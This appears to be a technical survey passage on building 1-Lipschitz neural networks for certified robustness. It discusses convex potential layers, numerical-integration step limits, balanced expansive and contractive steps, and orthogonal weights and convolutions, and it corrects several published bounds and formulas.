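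A single step size for all units can be wasteful. Suppose W has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). The first row sets ‖W‖² = 9 and the step 2/9, so the first unit flips its coordinate, while the second shrinks its own only to 78%. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) derives the CPL from an algebraic condition that allows a separate step for each unit. In the notation used here, the more general layer is

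x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b),

where T is any diagonal matrix such that T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. The CPL is the case where every diagonal entry of T equals ‖W‖². In the example, T can have the entries 9 and 1, and both units then flip their coordinates. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) gives a formula for T that uses sums of absolute values in place of the spectral norm, with trainable numbers to adjust it. With ReLU, dividing each row of W and its bias by the square root of the matching entry of T turns this layer back into an ordinary step of size 2 with a matrix of norm at most one. The general form therefore changes how training reaches a layer, and leaves the set of available layers as it was.

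### Other explicit methods and circle contractivity

Euler's method evaluates the field once per step. Runge–Kutta methods evaluate it at several intermediate points and combine the results, which follows the flow more accurately. With m evaluations, the intermediate points Yᵢ and the new point y are

Yᵢ = x + h·Σⱼ aᵢⱼF(Yⱼ), y = x + h·Σᵢ βᵢF(Yᵢ),

where the numbers aᵢⱼ and βᵢ define the method and the βᵢ add up to one. The method is explicit if each Yᵢ depends only on earlier ones, so that no equations have to be solved.

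Sherry and colleagues use a test called circle contractivity to decide how long a step may be. Apply the method to a one-dimensional equation in which the velocity at the i-th evaluation is λᵢ times the position, and write ζᵢ = hλᵢ. The numbers λᵢ may be complex, so that they can describe rotation as well as shrinking. One step multiplies the position by

K(ζ) = 1 + βᵀZ(I − MZ)⁻¹𝟏,

where Z is the diagonal matrix of the ζᵢ, M the matrix of the aᵢⱼ, and 𝟏 a vector of ones. The method is r-circle contractive if |K(ζ)| ≤ 1 whenever all the ζᵢ lie in the disk of radius r around −r in the complex plane. By a theorem of Dahlquist and Jeltsch, a step on any field that satisfies

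⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≤ −(1/L)·‖F(x) − F(y)‖²

is then non-expansive for h ≤ 2r/L. The Baillon–Haddad theorem puts the negative gradient of every convex L-smooth potential in this class. A layer with tied weights therefore needs h‖W‖² ≤ 2r.

For Euler's method, M = 0 and β = 1, so K(ζ) = 1 + ζ. The condition |1 + ζ| ≤ 1 defines the disk of radius 1 centered at −1, so r = 1 and the theorem gives the limit 2/L.

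Heun's method, which averages the velocity at the start with the velocity at the end of a trial Euler step, also has r = 1. For a field that does not change with time, its step is the average of x and the result of two Euler steps, so it cannot stretch distances if Euler steps do not. The fourth-order method RK4 has r = 1 as well. Heun's method therefore takes twice as much computation as Euler's, and RK4 four times as much, for the same maximum step. In an image-denoising experiment by Sherry and colleagues, the three methods gave almost the same quality, probably because only the end point of each trajectory matters there, not the accuracy along the way.

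Some explicit methods have no safe step size. Runge's second-order method takes half an Euler step, evaluates the field there, and uses that velocity to move the original point by the full step. In *Contractivity of Runge-Kutta methods for convex gradient systems*, Sanz Serna and Zygalakis (2019) show that for every h > 0 there is a convex L-smooth potential on which this method pushes two points apart. In their construction, two points start at distance 1 and, with hL = 1, end about 1.023 apart. The velocities at the two halfway points pull those points towards each other, but the method applies these velocities to the starting points. The line between the starting points has a different direction from the line between the halfway points, so the same velocities can push the starting points apart.

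Dahlquist and Jeltsch also showed that, among explicit methods, Euler's method allows the largest step per evaluation of the field. Sanz Serna and Zygalakis give a short algebraic proof that an explicit method with m evaluations can satisfy the sufficient condition for non-expansiveness only up to h = 2m/L, and that only m equal Euler steps in a row reach this limit. A more elaborate explicit method therefore doesn't allow a 1-Lipschitz network to take a larger step with the same number of evaluations.

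### What averaged operators add

Repeatedly applying a non-expansive map never increases distances, but the iterates need not converge. For example, with W = 1, b = 0 and σ(s) = s, the CPL sends x to −x, so its iterates alternate between x and −x. A map is α-averaged, for some α between 0 and 1, if it has the form (1 − α)x + αT(x) with a non-expansive T. The iterates of an averaged map converge to a fixed point if the map has one.

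A slightly shorter Euler step is enough to get this property, because

x − h∇V(x) = (1 − α)x + α·(x − (h/α)∇V(x)),

and the bracket is an Euler step of size h/α, which is non-expansive for h/α ≤ 2/L. The layer is therefore α-averaged if h‖W‖² ≤ 2α. In the sign-flipping example, a step of 1.8 instead of 2 gives −0.8x, and repetition leads to zero. The algorithm box in the paper by Sherry and colleagues prints the condition h‖W‖² ≤ 1, which makes every layer ½-averaged. Non-expansiveness alone allows twice that step, as their own theorem states.

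A chain of m layers that are all α-averaged is also averaged, with the constant m/(m − 1 + 1/α). For ten layers with α = 0.9, the constant is about 0.989. This rule guarantees that a ten-layer chain is ½-averaged only if each layer has α of at most 1/11, and the permitted step shrinks as layers are added. It is simpler to build a non-expansive network with full steps and average its final output with its input, which gives α = ½ at any depth.

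Using an averaged network matters in image reconstruction, where an algorithm applies a learned denoiser repeatedly. When Sherry and colleagues applied denoisers repeatedly to an image, the results converged for their averaged network but diverged for an unconstrained one. A classifier runs only once, and the formula for its certified radius uses only the margin and the Lipschitz constant, so knowing that the network is averaged does not enlarge the certificate.

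### Rotations

The field −∇V(x) + Ax, where A is a skew-symmetric matrix, also has a non-expansive flow, but the step-size proof does not cover the Ax term. For the field Ax, the inner product of the velocity difference and the separation between two points is always zero, but co-coercivity requires it to be negative whenever the velocities differ, whatever the value of L.

The matrix A with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) generates a flow that rotates the plane about the origin by h radians in time h. An explicit Euler step moves x by hAx, which is at right angles to x, so by Pythagoras it multiplies the length of x by √(1 + h²). Ehrhardt and colleagues set this calculation as an exercise to show that the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. With h = 0.1, a hundred steps stretch distances by a factor of about 1.64. Over a fixed total time, shorter steps reduce the stretching but do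 not eliminate it.

Implicit Euler evaluates the velocity at the end of the step, so the new point y satisfies y = x + hAy. Then x = y − hAy, and since Ay is at right angles to y, x is longer than y. The step multiplies lengths by 1/√(1 + h²), so it decreases the norm, whereas Meunier and colleagues write that implicit Euler increases it. They are right that it doesn't preserve length, but it would be safe for a robustness certificate because it only shrinks lengths. This error doesn't affect their experiments, which use only convex potential layers.

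The midpoint rule evaluates the velocity halfway between the old and new points:

y = x + hA(x + y)/2.

Taking the inner product of y − x with y + x gives ‖y‖² − ‖x‖² on one side and (h/2)·⟨A(x + y), x + y⟩ on the other, which is zero because A is skew-symmetric. The rule therefore preserves every length exactly, for any step size and in any dimension. Solving for y gives

y = (I − hA/2)⁻¹(I + hA/2)x,

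which is the Cayley transform of hA/2, an orthogonal matrix. For the plane rotation with h = 1, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Length after 1 step | Length after 10 steps | Angle per step (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1.41 | 32 | 0.79 |
| Implicit Euler | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Midpoint rule | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Exact flow | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The midpoint rule rotates points by slightly too small an angle, but this hardly matters in a network because training can adjust A. The exact flow is the matrix exponential of hA, which takes a lot of computation for large matrices and usually has to be approximated. Both versions are also used on their own as orthogonal layers.

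Meunier and colleagues combine a potential with a rotation by splitting the layer into an explicit Euler step for −∇V followed by a midpoint or exact step for A. Both steps are 1-Lipschitz, so their composition is too. A single explicit step on the combined field can also be 1-Lipschitz where the potential shrinks distances strongly enough. For the field −x + Ax in the plane, a step of size h multiplies lengths by √((1 − h)² + h²), which is at most one up to h = 1. But where the potential is flat, nothing offsets the stretching caused by the explicit step on A.

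### Implicit steps down a potential

Implicit Euler also works for the potential itself. The new point y then solves y = x − h∇V(y). Take a second pair x′ and y′. The old separation is

x − x′ = (y − y′) + h(∇V(y) − ∇V(y′)),

and by convexity the two terms on the right have a non-negative inner product, so the old separation is at least as long as the new one. This holds for every step size and needs no bound on the steepness. It even works for the field −x³, where every explicit step fails. In convex optimisation this map is known as the proximal operator. It picks the y that minimises h·V(y) + ½‖y − x‖², a compromise between a low potential and staying close to x.

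An implicit step requires solving a nonlinear equation for every layer and every input. Sherry and colleagues note that this equation becomes harder to solve as the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of W grows. The solution has an explicit formula for certain matrices, such as suitable orthogonal ones, but that structure is difficult to impose on the convolutions used in image networks. Meunier and colleagues implemented implicit steps and found the training time prohibitive and the first results uncompetitive. The proof applies only to the exact solution, so if the solver stops early, a certificate also needs a bound on the solver's error.

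### Convolutions and changes of dimension

In image networks W is usually a convolution, which computes each output pixel from a small neighbourhood of input pixels, using the same weights at every position. A convolution is linear, so the proof applies unchanged, with ‖W‖ the spectral norm of the full image-to-image map. For a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels (the values stored at each pixel), the matrix of this map would have more than four billion entries, although a convolution over 3-by-3 neighbourhoods has only 36,864 weights. The layer and the power iteration don't need the matrix itself, because they only multiply vectors by W and Wᵀ. Standard software provides multiplication by Wᵀ as a transposed convolution. This must be the exact transpose of W, including at the image border, or the weights are no longer tied.

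A step along a flow preserves the dimension of its input, but a classifier has to turn thousands of pixel values into a few scores, and usually adds channels along the way. Zero-padding adds channels without changing any distance. Sherry and colleagues extend the three colour channels in their denoiser to 64 by appending 61 channels of zeros, which later layers can fill. Truncation reduces the dimension by dropping entries. This cannot lengthen a difference vector, so truncation is also 1-Lipschitz. Meunier and colleagues use it in their classifiers. Any rectangular matrix with spectral norm at most one can also change the dimension while remaining 1-Lipschitz.

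Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising small blocks of pixels, and not all of them are 1-Lipschitz. Taking the maximum of each block is 1-Lipschitz if the blocks do not overlap. With overlapping 3-by-3 blocks centred on every pixel, changing one pixel can change nine outputs by the same amount, which stretches the distance by a factor of 3. Averaging separate 2-by-2 blocks has a Lipschitz constant of only ½. If a network contains three such averaging layers and the certificate counts each as 1, the certified radii are at least eight times smaller than they could be for the same scores. Doubling the output of each averaging layer corrects this and keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz.

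## Combining expansive and contractive steps in one network

A network is 1-Lipschitz if the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is at most one, so a layer that stretches distances by up to 25% can be paired with one that shrinks every distance to 80% or less. Celledoni and colleagues build networks this way, hoping to make them more flexible. In a chain of non-expansive layers, no later layer can restore a distance that an earlier one has shrunk. Meunier and colleagues, whose networks consist of such layers, acknowledge that their models "may not express all 1-Lipschitz functions".

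Using this freedom in training requires a condition that a program can check. For one of its theorems, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* leaves the first linear layer unconstrained and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz. This works in a proof but, as the paper notes, causes problems in an implementation. Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network also takes too much computation. Celledoni and colleagues instead bound how much one layer can stretch its input and how much the neighbouring layer must shrink its own, and restrict the step sizes so that the shrinking is at least as strong as the stretching.

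### Balancing the times of two flows

Suppose the data first follow a vector field Y with Lipschitz constant L for a time t̄. Distances grow by a factor of at most e^(L·t̄). The data then follow −∇V for a time t, where the potential V is μ-strongly convex, and every distance shrinks by at least the factor e^(−μ·t). If the inputs x and y end up at x′ and y′, then

‖x′ − y′‖ ≤ e^(L·t̄ − μ·t)·‖x − y‖,

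so the combined map is 1-Lipschitz if

L·t̄ ≤ μ·t.

With L = 1 and μ = 0.5, each unit of time along Y requires two units along −∇V. The exponents add up, so the order of the two flows does not matter. In a longer chain, it would be enough for the sum of all the L·t̄ to be at most the sum of all the μ·t. Celledoni and colleagues use a stricter condition, balancing each pair of flows separately. Each pair is then a 1-Lipschitz block, and stretching happens only inside the blocks. This lets the program adjust the times of one pair independently of the rest of the network.

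The condition is sufficient for every field Y but often stricter than necessary, and Y's one-sided Lipschitz constant ν can replace L. For the field σ(Qx) in the plane, where Q is a 90° rotation and the slopes of σ lie between 0.5 and 1, L is 1 but ν is at most 0.25, so t̄ could be four times as long for the exact flow.

In the main version of the construction, both fields have the same form. The network follows

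dx/dt = ±Rᵀσ(Rx + r),

where the sign, the matrix R and the vector r stay constant for a while and then jump to new values. The minus sign moves the data down a convex potential and the plus sign moves them up one. Control engineers call this a switching system.

### What the contractive partner needs

The balance requires μ > 0, and this rules out many of the layers that are safe on their own. Let the contractive field be −Pᵀσ(Px + p), with the leaky activation function σ(s) = max(s, as) for some a between 0 and 1. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a, so its slope is never below a. For two inputs x and y this gives

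⟨∇V(x) − ∇V(y), x − y⟩ ≥ a·‖P(x − y)‖² ≥ a·λ·‖x − y‖²,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of PᵀP. The potential is therefore μ-strongly convex with μ = aλ, and the guaranteed rate is zero if either factor is.

The factor a is zero for ReLU. Two inputs at which all units are inactive do not move, so the distance between them stays the same and any earlier expansion is not offset. Tanh has a similar problem because its slope approaches zero for large inputs. A slide in *A dynamical systems view to Deep learning* (Celledoni, 2024) describes the field as contractive at a negative rate ν for any increasing σ, but tanh is increasing and has no such rate.

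The factor λ is zero if P maps some nonzero vector to zero. For example, a filter that averages neighbouring pixels maps a pattern of alternating +1 and −1 to zero, so the layer doesn't reduce the distance between two images that differ by this pattern. λ is always zero if P has fewer rows than columns, so a convex potential layer with fewer hidden units than inputs cannot compensate for an expansive layer, though it can still be a useful 1-Lipschitz layer.

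Celledoni and colleagues choose orthogonal weights, for which PᵀP is the identity matrix and μ = a. If the field Y also has orthogonal weights, then L = 1 and the balance condition becomes t̄ ≤ a·t. A larger a allows more stretching but makes the activation function closer to linear, and at a = 1 the contractive layer is only a scaling and a shift. They use a = 0.5 in their experiments.

The same paper extends the balance to weighted distances √(vᵀMv), where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, because Euclidean distance matches human vision poorly. Changing one colour value of one pixel by about 100 is a large perturbation in Euclidean distance, but people still recognise the object easily. The printed field, −Wᵀσ(MWx + b), has M and W in the wrong order. The proof works for −Wᵀσ(WMx + b). The printed field makes some weighted distances grow when, for example, σ(s) = s, M is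 diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0).

### Euler steps and the published condition

The network takes Euler steps, so the balance has to hold for the maps

x − h₁Pᵀσ(Px + p) and x + h₂Qᵀσ(Qx + q).

One option is to use so many tiny steps that the maps behave like the flows, but this makes the network deep and slow to train. Celledoni and colleagues therefore derive a condition for larger steps. Let g be the difference between the values of Pᵀσ(Px + p) at two inputs x and y. As in the proof of the step-size limit 2/L, the squared distance after the contractive step is ‖x − y‖² − 2h₁⟨g, x − y⟩ + h₁²‖g‖². For orthogonal P, the inner product is at least a‖x − y‖², and g is no longer than x − y. The Lipschitz constant of this step is therefore at most √(1 − 2ah₁ + h₁²). For the other step, the triangle inequality gives 1 + h₂. The pair is 1-Lipschitz if the product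 of the two bounds is at most one:

(1 + h₂)·√(1 − 2ah₁ + h₁²) ≤ 1.

With a = 0.5, the condition allows the largest h₂ at h₁ = 0.5, where the square root is about 0.866 and h₂ can be up to about 0.155. At h₁ = 1 the square root is 1, so h₂ has to be zero. The balance for exact flows allows a larger h₂ in both cases, 0.25 at h₁ = 0.5 and 0.5 at h₁ = 1.

To recover some of this difference, the paper splits each step into smaller ones. With two half-size steps of each kind, the condition applies to the halves, so half-steps of h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.155 add up to 1 and about 0.31. The network then evaluates each field twice but needs no additional weights.

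### A sharper limit

The square-root bound combines two worst cases that never occur together. The inner product ⟨g, x − y⟩ is smallest when every unit has slope a, but then the length of g is only a‖x − y‖. When g is as long as x − y, every unit has slope 1 and the inner product is large.

The exact constant takes only a few lines. Between two inputs, the output of each unit changes by d times the change in its input, with d somewhere between a and 1. Let D be the diagonal matrix of these numbers. Then g = PᵀDP(x − y), so the contractive step multiplies x − y by the matrix

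I − h₁PᵀDP.

This matrix is symmetric, and for a square orthogonal P its eigenvalues are the numbers 1 − h₁d, which lie between 1 − h₁ and 1 − ah₁. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the larger of 1 − ah₁ and h₁ − 1. As long as h₁ is at most 2/(1 + a), this is 1 − ah₁, and the pair is 1-Lipschitz if

h₂ ≤ ah₁/(1 − ah₁).

With a = 0.5, the limit on h₂ is 1/3 at h₁ = 0.5, more than twice the published value. It is 1 at h₁ = 1, where the published condition allows no stretching, and reaches its maximum of 2 at h₁ = 4/3. No condition on the step sizes alone can allow a larger h₂, because for some biases and inputs, every unit of the expansive step has slope 1 and every unit of the contractive step has slope a. The pair then multiplies distances by exactly (1 + h₂)(1 − ah₁).

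The square-root bound would be tight for a contractive field that also rotates. For example, the field −(0.5x + 0.866Ax) in the plane, where A is a quarter turn, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and shrinks distances at rate 0.5, like the contractive field above. An Euler step along it multiplies every distance by √(1 − h₁ + h₁²). The sharper limit depends on the symmetry that the tied weights P and Pᵀ provide.

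The sharper limit also changes the case for splitting steps. For a = 0.5 and a total h₁ of 1, the largest allowed total h₂ is:

| Steps of each kind | Published condition | Sharper condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Exact flows | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Smaller steps allow more expansion under the published condition, but with the exact constants they allow less, because a contractive Euler step shrinks distances more than its flow does (1 − ah is less than e^(−ah)) and an expansive one stretches them less (1 + h is less than e^h). Splitting the steps helps only when h₁ is large. For a total h₁ of 2, a single contractive step has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and allows no expansion, while two steps of 1 allow a total h₂ of 2.

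A pair at the published limit of h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.155 in fact has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.866. Two such pairs in a row have a constant of at most 0.75, and twelve layers of two pairs each have a constant of at most 0.75¹², or about 0.03. The network is 1-Lipschitz, but it shrinks all distances by a factor of at least thirty. A certificate computed with a constant of 1 therefore gives radii at least thirty times smaller than the same scores would justify, and gradients shrink by at least the same factor as they pass back through the layers.

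The sharper limit makes it possible to avoid this loss. With a = 0.5 and h₁ = 4/3, the contractive step replaces each entry zᵢ of the vector z = Px + p by zᵢ − (4/3)σ(zᵢ), which equals −|zᵢ|/3. An expansive step with h₂ = 2 and all its units active then multiplies every distance by 3. Together, the two steps fold each coordinate at zero and otherwise preserve distances between nearby points, much as a convex potential layer can.

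Later publications have not adopted a sharper bound. The August 2023 revision by Celledoni and colleagues added experiments but kept the square-root estimate. In 2024, Celledoni presented the same pair of layers without a new condition. Ehrhardt and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, calculated the exact factor |1 − h| for a quadratic potential, but they built their classifiers only from non-expansive layers.

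### The layers used for images

For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, convolutions take the place of P and Q. The network raises the number of channels from 3 to 32, 64 and then 128, and has four layers at each of these widths, so twelve in all. Each layer applies four half-size steps:

1. a contractive step of size h₁/2,
2. a possibly expansive step of size h₂/2,
3. the contractive step again, with the same weights,
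4. the possibly expansive step again, with the same weights.

The possibly expansive step is x + h₂σ(Qx + q), without the Qᵀ of the earlier formula. The bound is still 1 + h₂, because it requires only that Q has a spectral norm of at most one and σ is 1-Lipschitz. Celledoni and colleagues report that this version gave better results and was easier to train, possibly because the Jacobian of the step no longer has to be symmetric, so a single step can also rotate the data. The step is not always expansive. With Q = −I and a small h₂, it shrinks every distance.

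The step sizes h₁ and h₂ are trainable, like the weights. A training update can push them out of the allowed region, so the program checks every pair after each update and moves it back if necessary. This check does not use the weights and assumes that P is orthogonal.

The revised paper adds a flexible variant in which training also decides whether the second kind of step stretches or shrinks. Each layer first takes one full step x + h₂Aᵀσ(Ax + b), this time with ReLU and tied weights, and then two contractive half-steps of size h₁/2. For positive h₂, the square-root bound gives the condition

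(1 + h₂)(1 − ah₁ + h₁²/4) ≤ 1.

If h₂ is negative, the first step moves down a convex potential and is non-expansive on its own. The program then only has to keep h₂ above −1.9, slightly inside the limit of −2 that applies when the weights have norm one.

After each update, the program first forces h₁ into the range from 0.11 to 1.9 and then lowers h₂ as far as the condition requires. For example, if an update produces h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1, h₁ stays the same and h₂ drops to about 0.23. This rule gives up more expansion than a true projection, which would move to the nearest allowed point, where h₁ is about 0.7. The largest h₂ the condition allows is 1/3, at h₁ = 1. With the exact constant of the contractive half-steps, the limit at that h₁ would be about 0.78.

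Training does not always produce expansive steps, even when the network allows them. In the flexible networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, some of the learned h₂ were negative, and with one training setting almost all were.

### An experiment with points in the plane

Celledoni and colleagues tested whether mixing the two kinds of field helps by training small networks to classify points in the plane. Every network had ten residual layers, the leaky activation function with a = 0.5, and trainable weights, biases and step sizes. The weight matrices were exactly orthogonal because the program computed each one as the matrix exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix. They ran the training 100 times for each of three families of network: those with only contractive fields −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), those with only general fields σ(Ax + b), and those that alternated between the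 two.

| Fields | Median test accuracy | Median total time |
|---|---|---|
| Contractive and general, alternating | 98.0% | 1.84 |
| General only | 99.0% | 7.53 |
| Contractive only | 97.3% | 19.82 |

The total time is the sum of a network's ten step sizes. The paper uses it to measure how much the layers transform the points, and concludes that alternating expansive and contractive steps gives a more natural and efficient solution because it reaches nearly the best accuracy in the shortest total time.

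The differences in total time are partly a consequence of the different limits on step size. A contractive layer with orthogonal weights may take steps of up to 2, so ten of them can reach a total of 20. If the alternating layers form five pairs under the single-step condition, their total can be at most 5, or 10 if each step is split in two. Total time is also a poor measure of computation, because all three families have ten layers and do about the same amount of computation whatever their step sizes.

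The median of 19.82 for the contractive networks also means that in a typical run nearly every step was close to the maximum of 2. With z = Px + p as before, a step of 2 replaces each entry z by z − 2σ(z), which is −z for positive entries and z for negative ones. This is the absolute value with its sign reversed. Training had made the contractive residual networks very close to ordinary networks with orthogonal weights and absolute-value activations, for which "integration time" has little meaning.

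The 99.0% for general fields is not a fair comparison either. The paper describes all the networks in this experiment as 1-Lipschitz, but its step-size conditions cannot establish this for networks built only from general fields, because each layer has a bound of 1 + h and there are no contractive layers to offset it. For ten layers with equal steps and a total time of 7.53, the product of these bounds is about 270. The true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller, but without a guarantee these networks should be classed as unconstrained. The remaining comparison, between the mixture and purely contractive fields, favours the mixture by 0.7 percentage points on one two-dimensional data set.

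Murari and Sherry (2024), in *Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness*, say that combining the two kinds of layer gives similar gains in robustness with better expressivity. The planar experiment supports only the claim that mixed networks of this small size train at least as well as contractive ones. It does not establish that mixed networks can represent functions that non-expansive layers cannot. For classifiers with a single output, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* proves that non-expansive gradient steps can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if the network can be arbitrarily wide and deep. Celledoni and colleagues' approximation theorem for mixtures of flows does not limit the Lipschitz constant, so it does not settle the question for 1-Lipschitz networks. Any advantage of expansive steps would have to be in how well networks of a practical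 size train.

### Where the implementation departs from the theorem

In the image networks, the weights are only approximately orthogonal. Training starts from orthogonal convolutions and adds a loss penalty that grows as they move away from orthogonality. The penalty makes large deviations unlikely but does not exclude them. Deviations would matter little for a purely non-expansive layer, which needs only an upper bound on the spectral norm, but a contractive layer that has to offset expansive steps also needs a lower bound on the singular values of P.

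If s is the smallest singular value of P and S the largest, the contractive step has a Lipschitz constant of at most the larger of

1 − ah₁s² and h₁S² − 1.

With a = 0.5, h₁ = 0.5 and the published maximum h₂ = 0.155, the guarantee holds as long as s is at least about 0.73 and neither P nor Q has a norm above one. The slack in the square-root bound therefore absorbs moderate errors in orthogonality. The sharper limit of h₂ = 1/3 leaves no slack. If the singular values of P and Q range from 0.9 to 1.1, the Lipschitz bound rises to 1.09 for one pair and to about 8 for the 24 pairs of a twelve-layer network. Anyone who uses the sharper limit therefore needs to make the weights orthogonal by construction or measure their singular values.

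In the worst case, P maps some direction to zero, and the contractive step does not shrink differences in that direction. Each pair with step sizes at the published limit could then stretch a distance by a factor of 1.155, and twelve layers of two pairs each could stretch it by about 32. With perfect orthogonality, the same step sizes give a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.03. The network's actual constant therefore can't be estimated well from the step sizes alone.

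Measuring s takes more care than measuring S. Power iteration on PᵀP gives S², and power iteration on S²I − PᵀP gives S² − s². If the second iteration stops too early, it underestimates S² − s² and so overestimates s, which makes the layer look more contractive than it is. A valid certificate would need a bound on this error.

The layers between the blocks are also not fully constrained. Three lifting layers, each of the form αWx, raise the number of channels. The program keeps the spectral norm of W at or below 1 but leaves the scalar α free. Celledoni and colleagues left it free to make training easier when the loss function requires large margins. In the experiments on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, the last layer is unconstrained as well. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the three values of |α|, the constants of the blocks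 and the norm of the last layer. If each α is 2 and the other factors are 1, this bound is 8, and the certified radii are an eighth of those for a network with the same margins and a constant of 1.

According to the paper, the blocks usually have small Lipschitz constants, which keeps the whole network 1-Lipschitz. The figure of 0.03 for twelve layers at the published limit makes this plausible, since it would offset lifting layers with a combined factor of about 30. But that figure assumes orthogonal weights, which the penalty does not guarantee, and training may settle on much smaller steps that shrink distances less. Checking the claim for a particular trained network requires a calculation with the final values of α, the step sizes and the singular values of the weights.

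## Other layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most one

A convex potential layer (CPL) has its activation function built in. Most other 1-Lipschitz networks use the older arrangement of alternating linear layers and activation functions, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most one. ReLU already satisfies this bound, so in a ReLU network only the weight matrices have to be constrained to meet it.

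### Spectral normalisation and Parseval regularisation

Spectral normalisation replaces the matrix W by W/‖W‖, and estimates ‖W‖ by power iteration, as a CPL does. This divides every singular value by ‖W‖, so singular values of 4, 2 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the layer shrinks differences in the third direction to a quarter of their size. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* describes the CPL as the "residual version" of spectral normalisation, because both use ‖W‖² to bound WWᵀ. With the same W and all units active, a CPL multiplies differences in the three directions by −1, 0.5 and 0.875. A CPL therefore barely changes differences in directions where W's singular value is small relative to ‖W‖, while spectral normalisation shrinks them almost to zero.

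Parseval regularisation tries to bring every singular value to one. It adds the penalty (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, where the norm is here the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on this penalty alone, with β and the learning rate both ½, replaces W by

W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

and so each singular value s by s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. This is the simplest form of Björck's algorithm, which finds the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. In real training, however, the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away, and some singular values may end up slightly above one. Fifty layers with a norm of 1.01 have a product bound of 1.64, so a certificate still needs measured norms.

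Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, run Björck's algorithm inside the layer instead, so that the data pass through the corrected matrix. They use two or three rounds during training and at least fifteen at the end. Stopping early leaves some singular values too small, but the bound still holds if they all start at or below one. Each round replaces a singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, which never exceeds one when s is between zero and one.

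### Gradient attenuation

Singular values below one cause what *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) calls gradient norm attenuation. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian, so a 1-Lipschitz layer can shorten the gradient but never lengthen it. If each of 20 layers preserves 90% of the gradient's length, only 12% reaches the first layer. The certified radii are also too small, as with pairs of steps that shrink more than they stretch. If all 20 layers shrink every distance to 90% of its previous value, the radii are too small by a factor of at least eight.

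Orthogonal matrices do not solve this as long as the activation function is ReLU. Anil and colleagues consider networks with one output, weight matrices of norm at most one, and activation functions that are non-decreasing, 1-Lipschitz and act on each entry separately. They prove that if the gradient of such a network has length one almost everywhere, the network is linear. These networks therefore cannot represent even |x|. ReLU removes the part of the gradient that belongs to an inactive unit, so the gradient keeps its full length only where every unit that matters is active. In training, most units in these networks stayed active, and the networks lost much of their ability to compute nonlinear functions.

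A CPL with one ReLU unit does produce −|x|. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because the gradient can also travel along the residual path when the unit is inactive. With more units, the Jacobian of a CPL can preserve all lengths too. If the rows of W have length one and are at right angles to each other, the Jacobian at each point is

I − 2WₐᵀWₐ,

where Wₐ contains the rows of the active units. This matrix reflects the directions of those rows and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. A CPL loses gradient only if the rows overlap or differ in length. Training does not enforce such rows, and Meunier and colleagues suspect that their certificates are weaker than those of orthogonal layers for this reason.

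### Activation functions that preserve length

Anil and colleagues combine orthogonal weights with an activation function called GroupSort, which divides the hidden values into groups and sorts each group. Since sorting only rearranges entries, its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. GroupSort with groups of two is called MaxMin. Sorting the whole vector at once represents some functions more compactly, but is often harder to train.

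On each pair of values, MaxMin in ascending order is a CPL with the single row W = (1, −1) and no bias. When x₁ > x₂, the layer subtracts (x₁ − x₂)·(1, −1), which swaps the two values; otherwise, it leaves them unchanged. This folds the plane along the diagonal. The absolute value folds it along a coordinate axis, and the Householder activation, a one-row CPL, folds it along a line set by its trainable weights. A rotation before and after turns one fold into another, so MaxMin and the absolute value are equally expressive when the surrounding layers are orthogonal.

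GroupSort cannot simply replace ReLU inside a wider CPL, because the proof in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* requires an activation function that acts on each entry separately with a slope between 0 and 1.

### Why convolutions are harder than dense matrices

Trockman and Kolter (2021) stress in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* that an orthogonal kernel does not make a convolution orthogonal. For example, the kernel (0.71, 0.71) has norm one. Convolving a one-dimensional signal with it replaces each value with 0.71 times the sum of that value and its right neighbour. This stretches a constant signal by a factor of 1.41 and erases one that alternates between +1 and −1.

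Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that, with a single channel and borders that wrap around, the only convolutions that preserve the norm of their input are shifts, possibly with a change of sign. Any other norm-preserving convolution has to mix several channels. Orthogonal convolutions with several channels form many disconnected pieces, and training that changes the weights continuously cannot move from one piece to another. For one-dimensional kernels of length K with n channels, Li and colleagues count 2(K − 1)n + 2 pieces, which is 258 for K = 3 and n = 64.

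Li and colleagues build their convolutions from simple steps. Let P be a matrix that projects the channel values v of a pixel onto a subspace. The parts Pv and (I − P)v are at right angles, so a step that leaves the first part in place and moves the second to the neighbouring pixel preserves the length of the whole image. Their block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) alternates vertical and horizontal steps of this kind and adds an orthogonal matrix H:

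H □ [P₁ ; I − P₁] □ [Q₁ , I − Q₁] □ …

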